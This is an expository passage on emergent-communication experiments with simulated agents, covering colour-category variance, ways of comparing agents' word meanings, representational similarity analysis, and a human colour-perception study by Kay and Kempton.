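Joris Bleys, a student of Steels and Belpaeme, repeated their colour experiment with 20 agents per population. In five populations, all the agents perceived colours identically. In five others, each agent's perception varied randomly along all three colour dimensions, with a standard deviation of 10. Communicative success developed in the same way in both groups, but category variance, a measure of how much the agents' categories differ, was 3.18 with identical perception and 6.45 with varied perception.

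The measured difference between private categories therefore doubled without a corresponding change in success. But part of this difference may not be a difference in meaning, because category variance compares positions in each agent's own colour space. If one agent saw every colour as 10 units lighter than another did, their categories would lie 10 units apart even if they used every word for the same chips.

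For a fairer comparison, researchers could stop all learning, show every agent the same large collection of objects one at a time, and record which objects it accepts as examples of each word. They could then compare the lists without matching the agents' sensor channels. This would also test the absolute judgements that Harnad found missing from the games, although the agents would need a threshold for accepting an object.

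The collection would have to include objects that the agents did not meet in training. The choice of objects also matters for representational similarity analysis. For squares with sides of 2, 3 and 5 cm, the area agent and the width agent rank the differences between the objects in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. For squares with sides of 2 and 4 cm and two strips, one upright (2 cm wide and 8 cm tall) and one lying flat, the correlation is −0.30. A high correlation also does not show that the agents represent the objects well, since Bouchacourt and Baroni's neural agents matched each other almost perfectly while losing much of what the pictures showed.

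When researchers can read the agents' concepts, they can count meanings directly. Steels and Kaplan recorded how often agents used each word for an object, and separately how often they used each meaning for a word. The first count showed that the population agreed on the word "va", and the second showed that agents used it with three meanings. Counting meanings is easy with categories like "the left half of the board", but much harder with neural networks.

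Researchers have to infer people's representations from behaviour, and what they infer can depend on the task. Kotchoubey, a psychologist who commented on the colour experiments, described a 1984 study by Kay and Kempton that used two greens and a blue. The first green was closer to the blue than to the second green, measured in just noticeable differences. When people had to choose the colour that looked least like the other two, they chose the blue, in line with the English colour names. But when they compared the colours in pairs, they judged the two greens to be further apart than the first green and the blue.
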